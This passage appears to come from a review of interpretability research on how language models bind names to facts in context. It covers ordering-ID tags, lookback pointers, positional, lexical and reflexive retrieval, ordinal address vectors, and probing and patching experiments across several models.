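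The proposed lookback mechanism has four parts. The source reference is information at an early token, such as Carla's ordering ID. The model copies it to two later tokens. One copy, the address, sits alongside the payload, which is the information the model will need. The other copy, the pointer, sits at an even later token. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload to the pointer's token.

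A question about Carla's cup requires two lookbacks in a row:

| Part | Binding lookback | Answer lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer, at the last token | ordering IDs of Carla and the cup | ordering ID of the coffee |
| Address, at "coffee" | ordering IDs of Carla and the cup | ordering ID of the coffee |
| Payload, at "coffee" | ordering ID of the coffee | the word "coffee" |

The test for the answer lookback's pointer used a counterfactual story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the answer is "tea". The state at its last token was then copied into the original run. If that state contains the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contains a pointer to the first drink, the model should output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. If it contains only Carla's name, the output should remain "coffee". Copying the state at layers between 34 and 52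 consistently produced "beer". Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore appears to replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56.

Another experiment tested whether the addresses are made of names. Prakash and colleagues used a counterfactual story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the states at "beer" and "coffee" with the states at the same words in the reordered story. Each drink still had the same owner, so only the order of mention differed. If the addresses were made of names, the answer would have stayed "coffee", but for replacements between layers 33 and 38, it changed to "beer".

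They located the source references by altering the states at the names and containers in layers 20 to 34. This changed the answer only when they held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the model copied the altered ordering IDs into both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same. For the same reason, when Feng and Steinhardt swapped both sets of tags, their model's answers returned to normal.

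A mismatch between the two copies also appears when the story adds that one character can see the other. Altering only the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and altering only the tokens after it worked from about layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were altered together. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model has made its two copies by those layers, so changing only one breaks the match. They are less sure what payload this lookback retrieves.

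They suggest that models learn lookbacks because they process the story before the question. A model can store addresses beside information that might be useful, then create the pointer once the question arrives. The facts in these stories never change, though. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts in which someone puts objects into containers, removes them or moves them. The models gathered the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating the contents step by step. For removals, they used a tag that suppressed the object everywhere, which led to predictable errors. Results from fixed facts may therefore not apply to texts in which the facts change.

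### How a tag can be ordered but independent of position

Feng and Steinhardt's position independence result is compatible with later evidence that models bind items by their order, which *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as a common finding. The position independence experiment changes where an internal state is placed, while the later experiments change what the state contains.

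| Experiment | Token positions | Tags or ordering IDs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt exchange position encodings | exchanged | same | almost always the same |
| Feng and Steinhardt exchange one set of tags | same | exchanged | reversed |
| Dai and colleagues (2024) insert "ah, ah" and push one step | later facts shifted | one place further | the next fact, as without "ah, ah" |
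| Prakash and colleagues copy drink states from a reordered story | same | exchanged | reversed |

Feng and Steinhardt moved the position encodings after the model had already read the text and formed its tags, and the state at "Thailand" kept tag 2 wherever they moved it. This is evidence against the model using token position to bind items, but it doesn't rule out a tag that records order of mention. Their own definition, which gives the k-th pair the k-th tag, allows for such a tag.

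Such a tag is arbitrary in that it does not depend on who Bob is or what he eats, but it changes if the two sentences are swapped.

These experiments don't show whether the model counts names or facts. In most of the texts, each fact has one name and one attribute, so the second name always belongs to the second fact. Zhou separated the order of names from the order of facts and found that the query state follows the order of facts.

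Ordered tags may also be only part of the mechanism. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies one subspace for order and another for word identity in the vectors that attention compares. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found lexical and reflexive retrieval alongside retrieval by order. Prakash and colleagues' stories contain only two characters, so they could not show how the balance between these kinds of retrieval shifts in a longer list.

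## Making position and meaning point to different answers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied how a model finds facts in longer lists by using pairs of texts in which positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval each lead to a different word.

### One swap, four possible answers

Their worked example has four facts.

| Place | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
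| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The experimenter copies the query state from the counterfactual run into the original run. In the counterfactual run, the question is about Ann, her fact is second in the list, and the answer is "pie". The original run's new answer depends on which of these details the copied state contains.

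| Kind of retrieval | Content of the copied state | Matching fact in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second" | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| The copy has no effect | – | Tim loves tea | tea |

Most of the tasks used groups of three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". The question named two items and asked for the third. Each list had 20 groups, and each of the three kinds of retrieval could point to any place in the list.

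For each model, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the last layer at which the query state did not yet contain the other text's answer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the query state contained the information used for retrieval at layers 16 to 18.

### A pointer or the answer itself

The answer "pie" could come from a pointer to the word or from the word itself. As in the quince example, Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished the two by using a word that does not appear in the original text. They changed the counterfactual text so that Ann loves cod.

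At the chosen layer, the model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the state contained a pointer. When the experimenters copied the state one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it was not simply avoiding a word that was absent from the text. They ran this test on questions whose answer comes first in its group, where reflexive retrieval is strongest.

A second experiment left the word in the text but prevented the last token from attending to it. The reflexive answer disappeared at the chosen layer and returned one layer later, as expected if the model follows a pointer between the two layers.

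Lexical retrieval can fail in a similar way. If the counterfactual question is about Max, who does not appear in the original text, the copied name matches nothing. The model then uses position instead and often picks a fact near the right place.

### Position at the ends, words in the middle

With 20 groups, positional retrieval almost completely determined the answer when the copied state pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a middle group, positional retrieval explained only about 20% of answers. Many answers that fit none of the three kinds of retrieval came from groups close to the one that position indicated, as if the model located the group only approximately.

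Lexical and reflexive retrieval made up for this in the middle. When the answer came last in its group, the model relied mainly on lexical retrieval. It relied on reflexive retrieval when the answer came first, and used both when the answer came between the other two items.

This pattern arises because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "The ball is in box Q", the vector at "ball" contains nothing about the box, so the model needs a pointer to answer a question about box Q. It can store a pointer to "ball" at "Q" and fetch it when "Q" appears again in the question.

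Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this explanation by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B. For questions like "What is in box Q?", preventing the "Q" in the question from attending to the earlier "Q" and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions about which box holds the ball, they blocked attention from "ball" in the question to every object and box in the list, and accuracy was still 90%. The model can therefore form the lexical key from the question alone, but it must get the pointer from the facts.

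All nine models, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern on two tasks. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B also showed it on eight other tasks. Within the Qwen family, positional retrieval was stronger in larger models.

The weakness in the middle grew as the number of groups rose from 3 to 20. Longer lists contain more tokens, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with filler to make them all the same length. The results changed little, which suggests that the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. The effect of the number of groups also explains why earlier work on two or three facts found that position was enough.

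### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three kinds of retrieval in a formula that gives each group i a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval indicate. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so neighbouring groups also receive some of the positional score. Its width, σ, depends on the place in the list. 1{i = i_L} equals 1 when i = i_L and 0 otherwise, and the reflexive term works the same way. The weights w_lex and w_ref can also vary with the place in the list, but w_pos is constant.

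In the example with Ann and Tim, i_P is 2, i_L is 1 and i_R is 3. The bell curve gives "jam" the highest score and "ale" and "pie" somewhat lower ones. The lexical term then adds to the score for "ale" and the reflexive term to the score for "pie", while "tea" gets only the curve's value at place 4. Turning the scores into probabilities gives a prediction for each word.

To fit the formula to Gemma-2-2B, the researchers made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of three places and averaged the model's probabilities. They used 70% of these averages for fitting and kept the rest for validation and testing. Their similarity score is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The table shows the scores for a task about musicians.

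| Formula | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

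On average, the full formula scores 0.95, exact position 0.44 and a uniform guess 0.50. This comparison makes position look worse than it is, because a formula that puts all its probability on one group scores badly whenever the model spreads its probability, even if both favor the same group. Allowing position to blur raises its average score to about 0.76, which closes more than half the gap to the full formula. The remaining gap is better evidence for lexical and reflexive retrieval, particularly because removing each term hurts the fit most where it should under the theory.

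The score of 0.95 describes averages over many swaps, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. It also comes from an artificial situation in which the three keys disagree, whereas in ordinary texts they all indicate the same fact. When the researchers made position agree with one of the other two keys, the model consistently gave the answer they shared.

The effects also interact. When lexical and positional retrieval indicated nearby groups, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When lexical and reflexive retrieval indicated nearby groups, the lexical effect weakened. The formula omits these interactions, but its high score suggests they matter little on average.

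To test whether the account holds in longer texts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The pattern stayed much the same as the text grew about tenfold. With more filler, lexical retrieval lost influence, while positional retrieval gained slightly but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Filler would not have affected a mechanism that counted the groups perfectly. They suggest that weaker lexical retrieval and less precise positional retrieval may together explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

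### Separating order from words inside attention

Copying a whole query state shows what the state does but not where the keys are within it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for them in attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. A head computes a query vector q at the current token and a key vector k at each earlier token, and it attends most where the product of the two is largest. Because that product is a single number, it does not reveal whether the vectors matched on order, on the word or on something else.

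The method compares two averages of the products between all the components of q and k:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | the feature matches] − E[q kᵀ | the feature does not match]

If the two averages differ only in the feature, everything else cancels, and ΔC contains only the interaction due to that feature. A standard matrix decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions in which q and k represent the feature.

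The texts listed nine objects in boxes. To isolate word identity, the researchers replaced the object being asked about, for example changing "jam" to "pen" in both the question and the statement about its box, and kept its place in the list. To isolate order, they shuffled the same nine objects and always asked about the same one. This second contrast isolates order less well, because the box with the matching place is also the box that holds the object. To reduce this problem, the researchers tested the resulting directions on questions about other objects.

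In Llama 3.1-8B, order usually occupied two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten. Swapping either component between the correct box and another box moved some of the head's attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random components had almost no effect. Qwen 3-4B gave similar results.

These results support the claim that models use order and words together, and show that a single head can combine them. They do not test reflexive retrieval, because the method finds only features the experimenter specifies in advance. Part of the attention score remains unexplained, so the heads may also be matching on other features.

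### Sorting texts by whether position explains them

A hypothesis with an average success rate of 50% could be half right about every text or completely right about half of them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a way to tell which. They take texts that the model answers correctly and swap internal states between every pair. Two texts count as connected if the hypothesis predicts the result of the swap in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

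They applied it to Gemma-2-2B with lists of ten groups and the hypothesis that the query state contains only the position of the group in question. Only 24% of all pairs were connected. The well-explained texts mostly had questions about the first three groups or the last one, while the others mostly had questions about the fourth to the ninth. The method had revealed the weakness in the middle of the list, although no one had set it up to compare positions.

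When a simple rule selected new texts by these places in the list, 90% of swaps in the selected texts gave the predicted result. A classifier using features of the model's internal state reached 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the states themselves distinguish the two kinds of text. Place in the list is therefore a good guide to where positional retrieval works, with some exceptions.

In a simpler test, the method also found what a hypothesis was missing. A small network had learned to compute "(A and B) or C", which always gives the same output as "(A or C) and (B or C)". Li and colleagues began with a hypothesis about the output alone. The texts split according to whether "A and B" was true, so they added that as an intermediate step and concluded that the network used the first formula. In the binding task, the method shows where the position hypothesis fails, but the researcher still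 has to propose lexical or reflexive retrieval as the missing part.

### How many pairs a model can recall

The swaps make keys conflict, so they do not show what causes errors in ordinary use. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many pairings a model can recall before it begins to fail. The model read K nouns paired with K action words, sometimes followed by unrelated filler, and then had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The paper's measure, K₅₀, is the number of pairs at which accuracy falls to the midpoint between the model's accuracy with a single pair and chance.

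Among 11 models from four families, each with up to 3 billion parameters, K₅₀ grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling the size multiplied capacity by about 1.8. But in a coarser measurement of models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity in the Pythia family stayed between 3 and 6 pairs while model size increased 29-fold. In that measurement, models with newer training methods had a median capacity of 16 pairs, compared with 3 for older ones. Training methods may therefore matter as much as size, but the study included too few small modern models to separate their effects.

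Low recall does not by itself mean that a model failed to store a pairing. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a simple formula:

p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Here p is recall, b is the chance of guessing correctly, s is the probability that the model stored the pairing, and a is the probability that it can retrieve a stored pairing. Recall is the same when s is 0.5 and a is 1 as when s is 1 and a is 0.5, so outputs alone don't show whether the model stored only half the pairs or stored them all but could retrieve only half.

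The errors provide some evidence about the key. In seven models, a pair's place in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, and the overlap between the vectors for the nouns added almost nothing to the prediction. If the models had found facts only by matching words, and had matched equally well throughout the list, place should not have mattered.

But the wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than chance. A model that miscounted, or that used the blurred positional key Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, would be expected to pick neighbours more often. Recall was also best at the start of the list and did not improve again at the end. A pair's position may have affected how well the models stored or retrieved it without being the key they used to find it.

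The two studies are not directly comparable. Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, which could have removed any advantage for the last pairs. The neighbouring answers in the earlier study also came from altered states in which the keys pointed to different answers. In an unaltered text, the lexical and reflexive keys may correct small positional errors, leaving mostly other kinds of error.

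### Wrong answers with the right answer inside

To see whether a model retrieved the right answer but failed to give it, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from an internal state. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) used this method on the query states of 16 models given texts with eight pairs. They trained the probe on one set of texts, chose the layer on a second and measured accuracy on a third.

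Fourteen models made enough errors to analyse. When they answered wrongly, the probe still identified the correct word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight words. It did so 65% of the time for OPT-1.3B and no more often than chance for the weakest models. When the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question, the probe gave the new correct answer about half the time, so it was not just detecting which words were in the text or which came last.

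Because the pairings were new in every text, the probe could not have identified the action word from a state that contained only "third" or only the noun. When the model erred but the probe could still decode the answer, the query state must already have contained the answer or a pointer to it. Retrieval had at least partly worked, and the model made the mistake when turning the result into an output. Such errors are poor evidence about whether the model found the fact by position or by words.

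Ravulapalli and colleagues then tested whether the answer read by the probe could be used to correct the model's output. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the query state towards the probe's answer and away from the model's. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average, and from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B. These pushes corrected 10% to 67% of errors, while random pushes of the same size corrected 2% to 18%. The targeted pushes also made some correct answers wrong, up to 36% of them in one model.

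The method works better in some models than in others. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even a push towards the known correct answer repaired only 18% of errors. In a separate replication with a fixed layer and strength, pushing towards the probe's answer repaired at most 19% of errors in the four models outside the Pythia family. Information that a probe can read at one layer may have little influence on the model's answer.

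In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a similar gap between the information a model's states contain and the information it uses. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes on its states at the end of each sentence. While the model processed one character's description, its state also contained the previous character's trait, in a largely separate set of directions. The model used this second record to answer who came after whom and to detect when neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. But when asked for the tall character's name, it used only the states at that character's own description.

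This limit may matter when one word belongs to two facts. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the state at "food" has to link the word to Alice as the preparer and to Bob as the consumer. Open-weight models did little better than chance on questions about such sentences, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the newer models may have better ways to store several bindings, but they did not examine either model's internal states.

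### When the facts change

When a later instruction replaced the original pairing, the probe in *Legible Failures* did little better than chance on Pythia-1.4B's errors. One possible reason is that models do not store an updated list. Tang and colleagues found evidence for this with probes trained on CodeLlama-13B. In their texts, people added, removed and moved objects among seven boxes. A probe of the model's state just before the answer was nearly 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box named in the question, where chance was 50%. Probes for the location of every object were less than 30% accurate, where chance was about 12%.

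Added objects had much the same kind of key as original ones. Tang and colleagues found that the directions that carried the order of the original objects to the answer worked equally well for added objects, and that the directions identified from added objects worked equally well for original ones. However, mostly different attention heads connected the original and added objects with boxes.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a single swap. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then says to swap the items of Box S and Box R, and asks what Box R contains. The model could update both boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, or it could keep the original tags and redirect the search when the question arrives. In the second case, Box R has tag 1, the swap turns a search for tag 1 into a search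 for tag 2, and the object with tag 2 is the sock.

The evidence favours the second account. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through an updated record of Box R. Replacing the state at the end of the swap instruction affected the answer only for the box in the question, whereas a complete update should have affected the other boxes too. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

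One group of these heads appeared to determine where the model looks for the object. Oh and Demberg copied the group's attention pattern from a text in which the answer was the first object mentioned. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. In a control where the two texts had different objects but the answer was in the same place, the score of the other text's answer rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore direct the search and do not carry the object itself. The result doesn't identify the key they use, because an attention pattern shows only which tokens a head attended to, not why.

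A second experiment changed the vectors that produce the pattern. The researchers estimated the difference between two tags by averaging over texts with random words, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done. If the heads match tags, either changing the tag in the query or swapping the tags in the keys should redirect them, and doing both should have no net effect. The table shows how often each change made the heads attend mainly to the other pair.

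| Change | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Query only | 47% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Keys only | 31% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| Query and keys | 12% | 8% | 34% | 27% |

Only Gemma-2-9B clearly shows the predicted pattern. Oh and Demberg see a weaker version in Gemma-3-12B, based on other measures, but the query change redirected that model's heads less often than a random change did. In the Llama models, changing the keys had a clear effect but changing the query did not, and the two effects did not cancel when both were changed. These models may represent the tag in the query in a way that averaging does not capture, or their heads may select the object by some other means.

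Where the changes worked, they support a key based on order of mention, because averaging over random words removes most of what is specific to any one word. They do not show that order was the only key. The main tests used three boxes, and position is most reliable in lists that short.

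## Measuring how the internal state moves when facts are renamed or reordered

Zhou starts by measuring the internal state, whereas the swapping experiments altered it and read the answer. The main measure is the query change, which is the query state for a question about Bob minus the query state for a question about Alice in the same text.

### The hypothesis and its predictions

Zhou calls the proposal the ordinal addressing hypothesis:

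h = c + a_p + ε

Here h is the query state at a middle layer, c is an offset that depends on the text but not on which fact the question is about, and a_p is the "fact address" for place p in the order of mention. The central claim is that all texts share the same addresses, so a₂ stands for "second fact" whatever that fact is. Under the hypothesis, the remainder ε is small, and later layers answer with whatever the text states at place p.

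If we ignore ε, the query change from Alice's fact to Bob's is

(c + a₂) − (c + a₁) = a₂ − a₁

No name or food appears in the result, so a text about Ruby and Simon should give the same change. Swapping the two sentences reverses the vector, giving a₁ − a₂.

If the state encoded the person instead, new names should alter the direction of the query change, but exchanging the sentences should leave it the same.

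The addresses should also fit together. The change from the first fact to the second plus the change from the second to the third should equal the change from the first to the third. In lists of four facts, sums of this kind matched the direct change almost perfectly, with average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.)

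### New names and exchanged facts

The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at one layer chosen in advance using separate texts. For the two-fact texts, Zhou averaged the query change over eight pairs of names and called the average the ordinal vector. The test texts had 64 other pairs of names and different foods.

| Comparison | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change under new names, against the average | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
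| Average after exchanging the facts, against the average before | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |

Both rows fit the hypothesis. The signs were the same in eleven other models, and the weakest reversal was −0.44, in Gemma-3-4B without instruction tuning.

The first row is the better evidence against an explanation based on names, because the change for each test pair includes any effect of that pair's two names. Cosines of about 0.9 mean that roughly 80% of the squared length of a typical change lies along the shared direction. The second row compares averages over eight pairs, and averaging would have removed most of the effects specific to any one name.

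### Order of mention against the person named

With four facts, Zhou could compare how well order and person predict the state. Zhou subtracted the average of each text's four query states from each of those states, which removes the offset c, and then predicted what remained using two sets of templates. One set contained the average state for each place in the list, and the other contained the average state for each person. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for in texts not used for fitting.

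Order of mention explained 0.66 of the variation in Qwen, 0.29 in Gemma and 0.49 in Llama, and the person explained none. That comparison is biased against names because the names differed from one set of texts to the next. The template for "person 1" therefore averaged over unrelated people and would have predicted little even if the states had encoded only names.

A second analysis avoids the problem by keeping the same four names and foods and putting every person in every place.

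| Predictor | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Person named | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gain from adding the person to order | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

(A negative value means the template predicts worse than assuming no difference between the questions.) The name dominated the query state in the first layer, where it explained between 0.93 and 0.99 of the variation. Its share then fell to about zero as the share explained by order rose.

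In later layers, the requested food explained more of the variation than order did. Gemma had already begun this shift at the layer tested, where food explained 0.43 of the variation, about twice as much as order. Some of the variation that order doesn't explain in Gemma is therefore probably the answer itself. But much of Gemma's query change also varies from text to text. Differences among four shared addresses span at most three dimensions, and the best three dimensions for Gemma's changes captured only 41% of their squared length, compared with 70% in Qwen and 60% in Llama.

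### Adding the change in a new text

These measurements show that the query state contains the order of mention. To test whether later layers use it, Zhou added the averaged change to the query state in texts with new names and foods. One list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", and the question is about Petra. If later layers use the order, adding the first-to-second vector should make the model answer "amaranth".

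| Change to the query state | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector added | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random direction of the same length added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Replaced by the text's own state for the other question (the ceiling) | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the model answered with exactly the predicted food. Since the vector came from other texts, it could not have contained the word "amaranth" or the name "Freya".

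The vector might still have come from the wording of the questions, or from a list of names without any facts. Zhou tested this by computing directions from inputs without the facts and scaling every direction to the same length. Directions from the question alone never produced the predicted food. Directions from a list of the names in the right order produced it in 2.5% of cases in Qwen, 1.3% in Gemma and 3.9% in Llama, and shuffling the names reduced these rates to almost zero. At the same length, the vector computed with the facts produced it in 71.3% of cases in Qwen, 41.7% in Gemma and 10.3% in Llama. The control is convincing for Qwen and Gemma but less so for Llama, where the gap is only about six points.

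Copying a whole query state from another text worked better than adding the averaged change. If the other text's question was about its third fact, for example, the model answered with the third food in its own text in 80.9% of cases in Qwen, 72.0% in Gemma and 51.3% in Llama. On the same texts, the rates with the ordinal vector were 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8%. Llama's states therefore contain more usable information about order than the average captures, so its low score in the main test is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems.

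A vector computed from sentences about eating also works for other relations. After rescaling, its average success on sentences about owning animals, visiting cities, working in jobs, playing instruments and playing sports was always within five percentage points of that of the vectors computed from those sentences.

This seems to conflict with a 2026 result from Dai and colleagues, who mapped the states at the answer words onto a grid of people and relations. A map fitted to texts about one subject, such as cities, often worked poorly on texts about another, but it worked much better after they shifted the states by the average difference between the two kinds of text. Both results could be right, because Zhou removes this kind of shift by subtracting one query state from another in the same text. However, the two results concern states at different tokens.

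The vector calculated from lists worked less often when the facts appeared in short paragraphs. The paragraphs were 37 to 87 words long, with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts, and some facts named the food before the person, as in "The teff ended up in front of Sabrina". The vector succeeded in 44.5% of cases in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama, compared with 80.5%, 52.2% and 29.3% when the same facts appeared as a list. Recalculating the vector from paragraphs did not help.

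Success ranged from 34.6% to 84.1% across six Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it did not rise with model size.

### What the model counts

Zhou added filler so that the calibrated place and the calibrated token distance pointed to different facts. The models chose the fact in the calibrated place more often than the fact at the calibrated distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

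Another experiment reordered the facts without changing the questions. Each text described two people and two relations, such as what Alice and Bob eat and what they carry. If the vector encoded a switch from Alice to Bob, it should have kept working after the sentences moved. In Qwen, it succeeded in only 9.0% of cases. Choosing the vector to match the facts' new positions raised this to 69.7%. It also raised Gemma's success from 17.6% to 40.8% and Llama's from 6.2% to 15.7%, although Llama's ceiling was only 29.8%.

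In two-subject texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol's name is third but her fact is second. For such questions, the query state was closer to the template for the fact's position than to the template for the name's position in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama.

The models' answers were consistent with this. A vector can produce the predicted answer only if it starts from the address that the state contains. When Zhou chose the starting address by the order of facts, Qwen gave the predicted food in 65.3% of cases, Gemma in 34.0% and Llama in 12.1%. When Zhou chose it by the order of names, none of the three models ever gave the predicted food.

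This rules out a count of individual names, but two other counts would give the same result. The model could treat "Alice and Bob" as one item and count subjects. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, found attention heads that group two people joined by "and" before the model predicts a pronoun such as "them". Their task did not involve looking up facts, but the result shows that models can represent such a pair as a unit. They also found that models were less likely to use a plural pronoun when "with" joined the two people, so "Alice with Bob eats the apple" might be a better test.

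The model could also be counting foods. Every fact in the two-subject texts has exactly one food, so Carol's pear is the second food and also appears in the second fact. This possibility is serious because Prakash and colleagues traced answers to a pointer that contained the answer word's position among words of its kind, such as second among the drinks. A sentence like "Alice eats the apple and the fig" would separate the order of facts from the order of foods.

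### Crowded addresses

The addresses become less distinct further down the list. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 44% of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 25% in Llama and 13% in Gemma.

Zhou uses a simple model to derive that facts with isolated addresses should be easier to reach. In the model, random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the state, and later layers select the nearest address. If the nearest other address is at distance d from the correct one, an error occurs whenever the noise pushes the state more than d/2 towards it. This happens about 2% of the time at d = 4σ and about 31% of the time at d = σ.

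The data fit this well. Across 54 addresses from lists of four, six and eight facts, the distance to the nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation in success within each model. The first fact was the easiest to reach, with success rates of 82% to 95% in Qwen. As lists grew from four facts to eight, overall success fell from 75.6% to 33.7% in Qwen, from 48.4% to 21.1% in Gemma and from 20.1% to 7.2% in Llama.

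Removing facts from the end of a list hardly moved the addresses of the remaining facts. An address therefore depends much more on how far the fact is from the start of the list than on how many facts follow it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw a similar loss of precision when they trained classifiers to predict a group's position from internal states. The classifiers easily identified the first and last groups, but the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with list length. The two studies agree about the start and middle of the list but differ about the end, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found positional retrieval strong again and Zhou found only a slight recovery in most lists.

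### The layers where the address is shared

The ordinal vector works in only a few layers. In earlier layers, even replacing the whole query state with the state for the other question about the same text has no effect, presumably because later layers can still retrieve the original name from the question. In Qwen, the vector redirected at least 10% of answers when applied at layers 18 to 22 of 28.

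This range can end abruptly. In Gemma, success fell from 44.3% at layer 22 to zero at layer 23, although the ceiling was still 96%. In Llama, the vector succeeded in less than 1% of cases from layer 17 to layer 21, while copying whole states from other texts still succeeded in 30% to 36%. Those states must still encode the fact's position, but in a form that a single averaged vector can no longer change.

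In still later layers, the state contains the beginning of the answer. In one Gemma example, the original text's first two foods were apple crumble and pear tart, and the question was about the first. The copied state came from a question about a different text, where the answer was the second food, "baked trout". Copying this state at layer 22 made the model answer "pear tart", as expected if the state held an address for the second fact. Copying it at layer 33 produced "baked apple crumble", which combines the first word of "baked trout" with the original answer.

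### How order of mention emerges in training

Checkpoints, or saved versions, of the model OLMo-2-7B are available from throughout its training. Zhou tested ten of them, six of which appear here.

| Training tokens | Correct answers | Cosine under new names | Cosine after exchanging facts | Best R² for order in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 1% | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 17 billion | 25% | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
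| 42 billion | 50% | 0.70 | −0.61 | 0.52 |
| 210 billion | 67% | 0.79 | −0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3.9 trillion | 89% | 0.77 | −0.59 | 0.66 |
| Released model | 92% | 0.85 | −0.78 | 0.71 |

At 5 billion tokens, the query change has the pattern expected if it depends on names. It points in a different direction for each new pair of people and stays the same when their sentences are swapped. By 42 billion tokens, it has the pattern expected if it depends on order.

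This is a change in what the query state contains. It does not show that the model first found facts by name and then learned to find them by order, because at 5 billion tokens it almost never found them. A model that ignored the facts and only carried the question's name forward would produce the same two cosines.

The state also encodes order before the model makes much use of it. After 17 billion training tokens, order explained 29% of the variation, but the model was no more accurate than guessing among four foods. After 42 billion, adding the ordinal vector produced the predicted food in only 25.1% of cases, compared with 14.6% for a random direction. By 210 billion, these rates were 50.1% and 9.3%. The ordinal vector's rate at that layer then fell to 33.1% in the released model, partly because the layers where the vector works kept shifting during training.

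### By order, by name or both

Zhou concludes that a model represents the fact being asked about by its order of mention, not by the name in the question. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, for facts in the middle of long lists, models also relied on the word in the question, especially when the answer came last in its group, as the food does in "Petra eats the buckwheat".

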